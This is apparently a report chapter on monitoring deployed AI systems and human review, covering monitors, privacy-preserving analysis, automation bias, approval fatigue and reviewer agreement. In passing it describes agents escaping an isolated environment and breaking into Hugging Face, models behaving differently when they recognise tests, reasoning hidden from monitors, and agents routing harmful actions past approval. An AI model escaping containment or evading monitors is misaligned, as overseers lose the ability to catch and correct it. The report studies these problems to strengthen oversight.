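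Later review can use slower and more thorough monitors, but the agent keeps working in the meantime. OpenAI's high-priority alerts usually reach its security and training staff within 15 minutes, according to NDTV Profit. In September 2026, its monitors took no more than 15 minutes to flag a model that had reached the internet from a supposedly isolated environment, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. That is fast for a person, but a system that makes a million decisions a week makes about 1,800 in 18 minutes. OpenAI can limit the damage by having some critical alerts automatically pause the work while people investigate.

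OpenAI also replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident through its improved monitors. They raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the break-in. An alert that early during the actual incident might have let staff stop the break-in. But OpenAI ran the replay itself, after it knew what had happened, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent check.

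Most organisations will need both methods. The insurer could hold large payments and deletions until a monitor clears them, and review small payments afterwards. It would also need its own staff to read the alerts. When OpenAI monitors its models in other companies' products, it doesn't routinely send flagged cases to its own reviewers. Where the product allows it, the system can pause the conversation and show the user what it flagged, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams.

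### Clio and patterns across conversations

Monitors that judge one record at a time can miss problems that are visible only across many records. Reading private conversations to find those problems would be a serious intrusion. In December 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a system that uses language models to show the company's staff broad patterns in how people use its chatbot, Claude, without anyone having to read individual conversations.

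Suppose a woman in Leeds asks Claude to help her write to her landlord about mould in her son's bedroom. Clio handles her conversation in the following steps:

1. A language model extracts a few features of the conversation, such as the language, the number of messages and a one-sentence summary. Its instructions are to leave out personal details, so the summary might read "Help with a complaint to a landlord about housing conditions".
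2. Other software converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings have similar numbers, and sorts them into groups.
3. A language model reads a sample of the summaries in each group, along with some from outside it for comparison, and writes a title and description. This group might become "Disputes between tenants and landlords".
4. Clio discards groups that contain too few conversations or too few different users. Another check by a language model removes descriptions that could still identify somebody.
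5. Clio arranges the remaining groups under broader headings, such as "Legal and housing problems", and staff can browse them and see how common each one is.

Anthropic tested Clio on nearly 20,000 invented conversations with known subjects, and Clio reproduced the mix of subjects with 94 per cent accuracy. Clio also helped Anthropic find a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search results. No single conversation broke the rules, but many accounts used very similar instructions. Staff also used Clio to find mistakes in other monitors, which had flagged harmless questions about combat in the game Dungeons & Dragons. For safety investigations, a small number of authorised staff can trace a suspicious group of conversations back to the accounts behind it, so Clio doesn't guarantee anonymity to users who appear to be breaking the rules.

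The privacy measures also limit what Clio can find. A fault that harms three people would probably fall below the minimum group size and not appear in the results. Clio is therefore better at finding widespread problems than rare ones, and it can't replace a monitor that looks for 100 bad actions in a million. Its developers accept that it can't establish what a user intended, and that its findings may not apply to other AI systems. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists both limits, along with the trade-off between privacy and detail.

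Since February 2025 Anthropic has used Clio for its Economic Index, which matches conversations to the tasks that make up different occupations. Later that year OpenAI and academic economists published a study of ChatGPT in which software classified users' messages so that the researchers didn't have to read them. Google researchers developed Urania, a system similar to Clio but with a mathematical guarantee of privacy. Urania adds random noise to its results, so that including or removing any one conversation hardly changes what it reports. Clio's protection depends more on language models following instructions to leave out private details. Anthropic can test whether they do, but can't prove it.

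### The lack of validated methods

An insurer that wants to buy a monitor can't look up how many bad decisions it would catch. In NIST AI 800-4, published in March 2026, Rao and colleagues describe validated methods for monitoring AI systems in use as "nascent". They drew on 87 papers and three workshops in 2025, attended by about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Participants said they lacked trusted standards for monitoring methods and tools. One asked whether anybody had assessed the monitoring products on sale. Others didn't know what to measure, or what to do when a monitor found something unusual. Rao and colleagues didn't test any tools, so the report is better evidence of the problems participants face than of how well particular monitors work.

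One barrier it lists is a shortage of "ground truth", meaning decisions that somebody has reliably labelled as good or bad. In the example with 100 bad actions in a million, the insurer can estimate the false-alarm rate by reading a few hundred alerts and counting the false ones. Measuring how many bad actions the monitor catches is much harder, because reading records at random turns up so few of them. Even if the insurer read all million records and found all 100, its estimate of a 90 per cent detection rate would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. Testing the monitor on prepared cases would take far less work, but real faults may look different from the ones the insurer's staff thought of.

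The workshops also discussed how to combine human reviewers with language models that evaluate other models' output. Some participants said that organisations may not monitor at all because of the expense. Others mentioned the "streetlight effect", the tendency to look where data are easy to get. An insurer might monitor response times and customer ratings because its software already collects them, although neither would show whether its AI agent had refused valid claims.

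### How oversight may weaken

A monitor that works on this year's models may not work on next year's. For *Loss of Oversight*, AISI interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, governments, charities and universities, and reviewed the research literature. It identified more than twenty ways oversight could degrade. Models may stop reasoning in text that people can read, or store their memories as numbers instead of notes. Some can already recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. AISI also judged how likely and how serious each change would be in the period before AI systems can do all AI research themselves.

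UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* summarises the experts' disagreements about several of the most important questions. One was whether "latent reasoning", in which a model does its intermediate work entirely in its internal activity, will replace reasoning in text. If it does, monitors will lose their best source of evidence, and developers will depend much more on probes and on watching what models do.

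They also disagreed about whether monitoring and controlling actions would be enough to prevent harm. Developers can block a suspicious action, reverse it, or have the model produce another. If that is enough, a company can safely use a model without knowing whether it would misbehave if left alone. If not, the company needs strong evidence about the model before using it. The answer may depend on the kind of decision. The insurer can define a forbidden payment in advance, but it would struggle to write a rule that catches every unfair refusal.

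Another dispute was about "honeypots", staged situations that give a model a chance to misbehave. Good behaviour in a honeypot is weak evidence if the model could tell it was staged. Experts also disagreed about whether training a model to be honest about its own conduct would work in real use, or only in situations like those in its training.

Developers can slow some of these changes, for example by keeping reasoning in readable text. Rao and colleagues cite a prediction that this may require a "monitorability tax", meaning slightly less capable models or higher running costs. A company that accepts this would be at a disadvantage against competitors that don't. In December 2026 Taylor and colleagues reported that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems were already weakening.

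AISI warns that some of this loss could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely track many of these properties. OpenAI has published test data and code for measuring how much reasoning traces reveal, so that other developers can report comparable figures, but it left out tests that use private or restricted data. The insurer has a similar problem on a smaller scale. If its provider replaces the model behind the claims agent and the number of alerts falls by half, the new model may be making fewer mistakes, or the monitor may be missing more of them.

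## What human reviewers catch

We have assumed so far that the insurer's handlers recognise six in ten of the bad decisions they read. How many a real reviewer recognises depends heavily on working conditions, such as how many cases are waiting and whether the AI system's answer is already on the screen. In the worst conditions, a reviewer can sign every decision and catch almost none of the bad ones.

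### Automation bias

Automation bias is excessive trust in a machine's output. If the agent does not flag a fraudulent claim, a claims handler might pay it without checking the date of the photographs. Or the handler might sign a refusal the agent recommended, even though a garage's report in the same file shows the damage is new.

In a 2023 study in *Radiology*, cited by the EDPS, 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. After ten practice cases with correct suggestions, they read 40 more, 12 of which had wrong suggestions. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category for about 80 per cent of the mammograms with correct suggestions and 20 per cent of those with wrong ones. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

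Explanations don't necessarily protect reviewers from wrong recommendations. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians, also cited by the EDPS, software recommended antidepressants for invented patients. When the recommendation was wrong and came with a simple explanation, the clinicians chose significantly worse treatments.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue means approving requests out of habit after receiving many of them. A developer who has approved 40 harmless commands from a coding agent may approve the 41st, which deletes a folder, without reading it. This can happen even if the developer doesn't trust the agent and only wants the requests to stop. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of security research, describes a finding that the oversight that companies offer leaves users with either approval fatigue or uncontrolled autonomy.

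Hospitals had a similar problem long before AI agents. A 2006 review found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of the drug safety alerts on their computers. Many of those overrides were justified, but a doctor who dismisses most alerts may also dismiss an important one.

AI developers' own staff make such mistakes too. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed monitors' warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Alderson's *AI safety vs security* quotes this admission alongside an episode at OpenAI. On 27 June 2026 a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious scanning inside its research network, and responders traced the scanning to a cybersecurity evaluation. Two weeks later, agents broke into Hugging Face. Fatigue may not explain either case, but reviewers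 who mostly see false alerts have good reason to expect that the next one will be false too.

The American health insurer Cigna made very fast approval part of its process. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that software compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of tests the company would pay for. Doctors then signed the resulting refusals in batches, without opening the files. Over two months in 2022 they refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work, compared with 50,000 hours at ten minutes per claim. Cigna replied that the process sped up payment for common, inexpensive procedures and didn't deny anyone care, because patients had already been treated. The review rate was nominally 100 per cent, but the recognition rate must have been close to zero, because nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds.

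### Green's case against human-oversight policies

Many laws nevertheless rely on a person to catch a machine's mistakes. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policy documents from around the world and finds three approaches to human oversight.

| What the policy does | Documents | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restricts decisions made "solely" by software | 20 | An agency can avoid the rule by adding a token human |
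| Stresses officials' discretion to disagree with the software | 14 | People are bad at telling when to disagree |
| Requires "meaningful" human involvement | 7 | No policy defines it, and its usual ingredients are unproven or very hard to achieve |

Green cites studies of officials at work as well as experiments. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. When American judges overrode software that predicted defendants' behaviour, they often did so to detain people it had recommended releasing. They also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

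He thinks reviewers fail partly because their task is harder than the one the software took over. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to judge its predictions. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

Green also objects that a human reviewer makes a faulty tool look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a defendant's score from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that courts have no reason to use the scores unless they improve sentencing, which requires changing some sentences, and the court's worries about errors and bias then apply.

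The reviewer may also take the blame for other people's choices. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies that supplied the system blamed the investigators. The chief had said the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green would hold the chief and the suppliers responsible, since they had decided to use the system.

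He proposes "institutional oversight" instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing and provide evidence that any planned human review works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

Green's evidence is strong for the kind of tool he studied, but it doesn't apply equally to every AI decision. Much of it concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, which nobody can verify when they are made. A handler who checks whether a payment matches the policy has an easier task and might do much better. Green also acknowledges an exception among predictive tools in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

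### The European case for human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias as something overseers should remain aware of. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For remote biometric identification, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Like the Act's rules on logs, these duties don't yet apply to high-risk systems.

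The AI Act's rules on human oversight may be hard to enforce. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that oversight under Article 14 has to protect fundamental rights as well as accuracy. There may therefore be no agreed correct outcome to compare a reviewer's decision with. For example, an employer and its software supplier might define fair hiring differently. The paper concludes that expert testimony is, for now, the only workable way to prove that automation bias occurred. Before the Act was adopted, an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, argued that oversight can work but that the law should require tests of it. Article 14 does not require such tests.

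The EDPS's four conditions for effective oversight are much like the overseer's needs listed earlier: a way to intervene, enough information, real freedom to override the system, and intentions that fit the role. Its examples show how an organisation can undermine the last two. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which received different levels of help. Advisers could change the result, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some managers discouraged or forbade changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were supposed to check automated debt notices to welfare recipients, but performance targets rewarded them for the number they issued, and many sent them without a proper review.

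To avoid such failures, the EDPS recommends giving reviewers enough time and, during training, showing them examples of the system's failures. When a decision is not urgent, reviewers can record their own judgement before they see the system's. Two reviewers can also judge the same case without knowing each other's answers.

The EDPS agrees with Green that human review can't justify using a defective system. They differ mainly over the burden of proof. The EDPS describes conditions that organisations should create and audit, while Green wants evidence that the review works before an agency adopts the tool. Green's demand seems reasonable where a mistake could deprive somebody of their liberty or income, especially because an organisation can test its reviewers fairly cheaply.

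### An experiment on hiring and lending

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether reviewers prevent discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each chose between two applicants 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed addition and played a game in which they could return borrowed money or keep it. The professionals' pay depended on how many sums a chosen applicant had got right or how much money the applicant had returned.

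The researchers assigned 460 professionals to decide alone. Another 474 received advice from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality. The remaining 477 received advice from a "generic" system that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Its users had been told that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were as likely to follow the generic system's advice as the fair system's, and their oversight didn't prevent the generic system from causing discrimination. The fair system reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, because the professionals also overrode fair advice to suit their own preferences. In later interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the system's advice.

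These results don't show how much the professionals trusted the advice. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that they had largely ignored it, while the EU Policy Lab (2025) emphasised that they followed fair and unfair advice equally often. These findings can both be true, since people who ignore all advice treat fair and unfair advice alike. The EDPS calls the study a field experiment, but the setting was artificial: it took place online, and participants earned only about €4 to €6 from their choices. The study is better evidence that a warning and a human decision-maker don't remove discrimination than of how often discrimination persists in real hiring.

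### VioGén and the meaning of a low override rate

Spanish police use a program called VioGén to assess the danger to women who report domestic violence. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and the program rates the risk on a scale from none to extreme. The rating determines how much protection the police provide. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, officers can raise the rating if they think the danger is greater, but a 2014 study found that they kept the program's rating in 95 per cent of cases.

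This figure comes from the 2014 study, so it may not describe what officers do now. The EDPS presents it as the finding of an external audit, Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), but the audit took it from that study. Eticas argues that officers treat the rating as more than a recommendation, and cites a suggestion that they question it less when they are busier.

In Madrid in 2022, police accepted VioGén's rating of the danger to Lobna Hemid as low and sent her home without further protection. Seven weeks later her husband killed her (The Star, *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her*, 2024). In January 2025 the Spanish government announced a major overhaul of the programme after questions about its effectiveness (The Star, *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism*, 2025).

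Hemid's case shows that the rating could be badly wrong, but a 95 per cent acceptance rate doesn't show how often officers should have changed it. In general,

override rate = b × c + (1 − b) × w,

where b is the share of the system's proposals that are bad, c is the share of bad proposals the reviewer overturns, and w is the share of good proposals the reviewer overturns by mistake. Very different values can give the same result. Suppose two insurers each have a handler who reviews 1,000 refusals proposed by an AI agent.

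| | Good agent, careful handler | Poor agent, idle handler |
|---|---|---|
| Bad refusals proposed | 60 | 200 |
| Bad refusals overturned | 48 | 10 |
| Good refusals overturned | 2 | 40 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Bad refusals sent to customers | 12 | 190 |

The idle handler overturns one refusal in 20 more or less at random. A regulator who saw only the override rates couldn't tell the two insurers apart.

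Some official guidance treats a decision as automated if people agree with the software too often. Green thinks this encourages people to override the software more, which is the wrong remedy because their overrides often make decisions worse. Suppose an insurer's software refuses 1,000 claims, 60 of them wrongly. If the insurer told a careful handler to overturn 10 per cent of the refusals, at least 40 of the 100 overturned would have been correct.

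### Planted errors

An organisation can measure how much its reviewers catch by giving them cases it already knows are bad. Airports do this with Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage at unpredictable moments. The software immediately tells the screener whether they spotted the threat. The EDPS recommends similar methods for people who oversee AI systems, because reviewers who rarely see an error tend to become less vigilant.

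The insurer could add 50 wrongful refusals of invented claims to the handler's queue over a month. Reviewing them would take a little over eight hours, at ten minutes each. The careful handler would catch about 40 of them, and the idle handler would catch two or three. The careful handler's recognition rate would be 80 per cent, with a margin of error of 11 percentage points.

The same test helps the insurer estimate how many bad refusals the agent proposes. A second handler reads the 50 refusals that the first one overturned and finds that 48 of them were bad. If the first handler catches 80 per cent of bad refusals, the agent proposed about 48 ÷ 0.8 = 60, so about 12 went out to customers. For the idle handler, the second reading would confirm only ten bad refusals. Dividing ten by a recognition rate of 4 or 6 per cent gives a total of 250 or about 170. This estimate is rough, but it is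 enough to show that the insurer has a serious problem.

Planted errors have to resemble real ones. If the insurer plants only refusals with obvious arithmetic mistakes, handlers may catch nearly all of them and still miss subtle misreadings of the policy. Handlers may also learn to recognise the invented customers. The insurer must remove the planted cases from the queue before its software sends any letters or changes the fraud statistics.

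Planting errors in the queue can also change the catch rate it is meant to measure. In a 2005 experiment, people searching images for a target missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. Planted errors may therefore make handlers more alert. This helps while the planting continues, but the measured rate may overstate the share of errors that handlers caught in the months before it began.

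### Late warnings and the agent's own explanation

Even a diligent reviewer may get the evidence too late or in an unhelpful order. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies safety engineering methods to a hypothetical AI developer whose coding agents change the developer's own software. The earlier figures on monitoring delays at OpenAI and Anthropic come from this Oxford and SaferAI analysis.

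In one model of human review, the reviewer weighs the agent's code, the endorsement of the developer who requested it, the company's rules and a monitor's risk score. If the score arrives late, as it could at OpenAI, the reviewer relies mainly on the developer and the agent. The safety team may also realise from a correct warning that it should shut the agent down, but get permission too late to prevent the damage.

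The agent submits its code with an explanation of what the code does. Carlucci and colleagues argue that a reviewer who reads the explanation first tends to confirm what the agent meant to do instead of judging the code independently. They expect this to affect even careful reviewers with plenty of time. The insurer's handlers could have the same problem. If the agent writes that rust in a dent proves the damage is old, a handler may look for rust, find it and sign the refusal. A handler who hadn't read the note might first notice that the car had spent a month by the sea, which could also explain the rust.

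Green, like the EDPS, suggests having reviewers judge the case before they see the AI's output. This takes longer, so the insurer might do it for a random tenth of refusals. If handlers overturn 12 per cent of refusals when they judge the file first and 5 per cent when they read the agent's note first, the note is probably influencing them. The insurer would still have to check which group of handlers was right more often.

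Carlucci and colleagues also describe how review can deteriorate without any single bad decision. Staff grant exceptions to the agent's restrictions, remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and review more code each month with the same number of people. Each change may be reasonable, but together they weaken all the safeguards at once. Agents also write more of the tests and documents that reviewers use to judge the agents' code, so the tests may miss the same problems that an agent overlooked when writing the code.

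To detect this, Carlucci and colleagues recommend tracking how long it takes to act on an alert, how much agent-written code there is per reviewer, the quality of a sample of reviews, and how old the exceptions are. Developers would publish summaries and give the full figures to an auditor in confidence. The analysis relies on public documents, and the researchers say they haven't confirmed that any of these problems occur in practice. The experiment with 220 clinicians supports their concern about explanations, though it tested treatment choices, not code review.

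### Approval by severity and reversibility

Asking for approval less often can reduce approval fatigue. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, 2026) proposes three tiers of approval for AI agents that help financial firms' security teams.

| Tier | Typical actions | What the agent needs before acting |
|---|---|---|
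| 1 | Reversible routine work, such as summarising an alert | Nothing |
| 2 | Actions with medium impact, and drafts of notices to regulators | An analyst's countersignature |
| 3 | Severe, hard-to-reverse or customer-affecting actions | A named person's explicit approval, with a recorded reason |

In one example, an email that seems to impersonate a client asks for a transfer of €184,000. The agent rates the severity as medium and its confidence as 0.71, and recommends holding the payment, a step the bank can undo. The case goes to tier 2, so the agent must wait for an analyst.

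Tiers let reviewers spend their time on the actions that matter most. An analyst with six hours a day who had to approve 1,000 actions would have about 22 seconds for each. If 900 needed no approval, 90 fell into tier 2 and 10 into tier 3, the analyst could spend 15 minutes on each tier 3 action and over two minutes on each tier 2 action.

There is little direct evidence for this design. Fatouros and colleagues haven't yet carried out their evaluation, and their planned test of approvals would measure whether the system assigns prepared cases to the right tier, not whether analysts catch the bad ones. In 2025 Anthropic reported that confining its coding agent to a restricted part of the computer cut permission requests by 84 per cent in internal use. This shows that an organisation can remove most requests, but it doesn't show whether people read the remaining ones more carefully.

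The agent also assigns the tier, partly from its own estimates of severity and confidence. If it is confidently wrong about a harmful action, it may send that action to tier 1, where nobody has to approve it. The insurer could reduce this risk by setting the tier in ordinary software wherever possible, for example by sending every payment above a certain amount to tier 3. It should also have handlers read a random sample of tier 1 actions afterwards.

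Tiers save less time when many decisions have serious consequences. Refusing a claim affects a customer, so it belongs in tier 3. If the agent refuses 100 claims a day and each needs a 15-minute review, the insurer needs five handlers to cover 25 hours of review a day.

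## Judging decisions that have no single right answer

Even in the best working conditions, a reviewer can't say whether a decision was bad if no rule determines the right answer, as with the rust in the dent. Supervisors can still check whether competent reviewers agree, how the decision turned out, and whether many decisions together show a pattern.

### A formula and three judgement calls

Suppose a benefits agency pays £400 a month, less 55p for every pound a claimant earns above £200. A claimant who earns £500 should receive £400 − 0.55 × £300 = £235. If the agency's AI system pays her £290, anyone with her payslip and the formula can show that she received £55 too much. Two reviewers who disagree can redo the sum to find out who was wrong.

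Suppose an employer's AI system picks eight of 80 applicants for interview. It leaves out a woman who has half the experience the advert asks for but has taught herself the main software. Two recruiters would disagree about whether to include her, even though both had read her application correctly. A triage system, which decides how urgently patients need care, tells a man with a possible blood clot in his leg to see a doctor within two days. A more cautious doctor would send him to hospital at once. A chatbot advises somebody to give up a job to look after a parent, which may be good or bad advice depending on what that person values.

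| Decision | What a reviewer can check | What remains a judgement | What the results could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit payment | The payslip and the sum | Almost nothing | Nothing that the reviewer needs |
| Hiring shortlist | Whether applicants meet the stated requirements | How to weigh experience against promise | How the people hired perform, but not the others |
| Triage | The symptoms against clinical guidelines | How much risk to accept in borderline cases | Whether the patient got worse, if somebody follows up |
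| Personal advice | Factual claims and obvious dangers | What matters most to the person | Very little, since nobody sees the life not chosen |

### Agreement between reviewers

If competent reviewers often disagree, the share of bad decisions they catch depends on who does the review. *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI systems on professional work, had experts rank unlabelled pieces of work from their own occupation. Two experts agreed 71 per cent of the time, even though they spent over an hour on each comparison on average. In *MKA* (2026), which tests AI agents on professional tasks, people instead gave separate pass-or-fail verdicts on narrow criteria and agreed 99.8 per cent of the time.

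These percentages can flatter reviewers, who will agree often if nearly everything passes. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two reviewers would agree if each kept their own acceptance rate but assigned verdicts at random. Suppose two of the insurer's handlers read the same 200 decisions. Each accepts 90 per cent of them, and they agree on 85 per cent. By chance they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or only 0.17.

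| | Second handler accepts | Second handler rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First handler accepts | 165 | 15 |
| First handler rejects | 15 | 5 |

Each handler rejected 20 decisions, but only five of these were the same. If each had accepted half of the decisions, 85 per cent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) cites 0.60 as a common minimum for strong agreement, and notes that many texts require 0.80. The paper's three AI judges averaged a kappa of 0.118. They often agreed in one category, but only because they answered "false" nearly every time.

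Kappa can also be misleadingly low. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026), two groups of people gave identical scores 97.05 per cent of the time on one measure, yet kappa was −0.01. Nearly every conversation had received the top score, so a few disagreements determined kappa. An auditor should therefore publish the counts as well as kappa. Neither shows that the reviewers are right, since two handlers who learned the same outdated policy terms could agree perfectly.

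### How far experts agree about open-ended work

Several recent studies also compare experts with AI judges, which are language models that grade work by people or other models. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) compares the scores they give on business tasks. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), experts scored conversations for conflict resolution and project management after several rounds of practice with the scale. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) covers emotional support from AI systems, and *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) covers replies to users who show signs of psychosis.

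| Material | Measure | Experts with one another | People with AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional work (*GDPval*) | Agreement on ranking | 71% | 66% |
| Business tasks | Scores within ten percentage points | 46.7% | 40% |
| Workplace conversations | Kappa | 0.45 to 0.64 | Similar |
| Emotional support | Kappa | 0.40 to 0.80 | 0.63 to 0.72, against the experts' average |
| Replies to users with psychosis | Kappa | Not given | 0.56 to 0.75, against a human consensus |

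The AI judges agree with people about as well as people agree with one another, so they are a cheap substitute for a second reader, but they can't settle what readers disagree about. Their measured accuracy also depends on whose answer counts as correct. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a research review, describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83 per cent of the time but with the majority of experts only 51 per cent. A company selling that judge could truthfully advertise the higher figure. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) warns that the usual ways of checking AI judges assume each item has one correct rating, when it may have several.

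Experts can disagree even more when lives are at stake. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used eight five-point scales to rate 360 AI replies to invented users. They had detailed written descriptions of each score and a 90-minute session to practise together. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between replies, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Values below 0.40 count as poor agreement. The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies on suicide and self-harm than about replies on attention deficit disorder.

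Agreement was lowest on whether a reply made the AI system's limits clear. One psychiatrist wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional, and so gave 332 of the 360 replies a score of 2. Another was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. In 163 of the 170 cases where the second psychiatrist gave a 4, the first gave a 2, so the average was a 3, a score neither thought was right.

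With only three raters, the study can't show how much psychiatrists in general disagree. The correlation also tends to be low when the replies are of similar quality, just as kappa is when nearly everything passes. But when Jafari and colleagues interviewed the psychiatrists afterwards, each gave a coherent reason for their scores. More practice might not have made their scores agree more. A health service could settle the dispute about reminders by writing a rule, but it would have to choose which psychiatrist to follow.

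### Judging by results

When reviewers can't settle whether an AI made a good decision, supervisors can look at the results, but these may come too late to help. A hiring system that screens 10,000 applicants a month will have screened 120,000 before its first recruits have worked for a year, and the employer may have replaced the model by then. Results also have causes other than the AI's decisions. For example, a tutoring app is only one influence on its pupils' marks.

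A good decision can also turn out badly. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) makes this point about research that scores AI decisions by their outcomes. If a lender approves a loan with a 2 per cent risk of default and the borrower defaults, the lender was unlucky but not necessarily wrong. Luck tends to average out over thousands of loans, but not in a review of a single loan.

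A decision is harder to judge when it prevents anyone from seeing the result. A lender that refuses an applicant never learns whether they would have repaid the loan. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes this using the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge releases them.

A lender's records show how many approved applicants defaulted but not how many refused applicants would have, so they cannot show whether its AI system chose better than chance. Suppose the system approves 7,000 of 10,000 applicants, and 350 of those approved, or 5 per cent, default. If 40 per cent of the 3,000 refused applicants would also have defaulted, the system prevented 1,200 bad loans and refused 1,800 people who would have repaid. If only 5 per cent would have defaulted, it refused 2,850 people who would have repaid and did no better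 than random selection.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that researchers who tested credit algorithms only on approved applicants got a misleading picture of how accurate and fair the algorithms were for all applicants. Retraining on those approved applicants can entrench the mistake. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a simple mathematical example in which a system gets results only for the kind of person it already accepts. Those results are all good, so each retraining pushes the system towards its most extreme setting. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes a related problem in medicine, which it calls verification bias, where doctors know for certain who has a disease only among the patients they chose to test.

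The lender could approve a random 100 of the applicants its system would refuse. If 20 defaulted, it could estimate the default rate among refused applicants at 20 per cent, give or take eight points, but it would have made 20 bad loans to find out. A hospital couldn't run the same test by sending home a random sample of the patients its system considers emergencies.

Researchers can sometimes use differences between human decision-makers instead. If a lenient judge releases defendants whom stricter judges would detain, researchers can observe some of the missing results from how those defendants behave. This comparison isn't possible when a single AI system applies one threshold to everybody. In some cases people have to guess. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), on predicting recovery in neurological patients,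 uses experts' opinions about what would have happened to patients whose treatment made the true outcome impossible to observe. Experts can disagree about these outcomes too.

### Written criteria

Reviewers may agree more if supervisors ask several narrow questions instead of a broad one, such as whether advice was good. In the healthcare review, an AI judge that checked facts in summaries of hospital stays matched experts' judgements 89 per cent of the time. Another, which applied more subjective criteria to mental health counselling, matched them 73 per cent of the time.

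Written criteria worked well in a test of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, wrote 60 descriptions of patients. Three physicians used clinical guidelines to decide how urgently each patient needed care. They agreed with a kappa of 0.90 (using a version for more than two reviewers). Half of the cases had one correct level of urgency, and the other half, where the guidelines left room for judgement, had two neighbouring levels that were both reasonable.

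This let the researchers identify definite mistakes. In 33 of 64 replies about clear emergencies, ChatGPT Health told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. That rate may not apply to emergencies generally, because the replies covered only two conditions, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 mistakes. In a separate test of four textbook emergencies, such as stroke, ChatGPT Health made no such mistake. The three physicians' kappa may be higher than independent physicians would achieve, because all three belonged to the research team and one had compiled the guidelines.

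Criteria help less when their wording needs interpretation. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) had three AI judges check 5,000 replies against OpenAI's written specification for its models. The judges flagged 48.1, 36.5 and 35.5 per cent of them. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.42, and most disagreements arose because the judges read the principles differently, not because they overlooked something. The psychiatrists' detailed scales had the same weakness. The most useful criteria are questions a reviewer can answer from the file, such as "Did the reply tell the patient to call an ambulance?"

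### Comparing outcomes across groups

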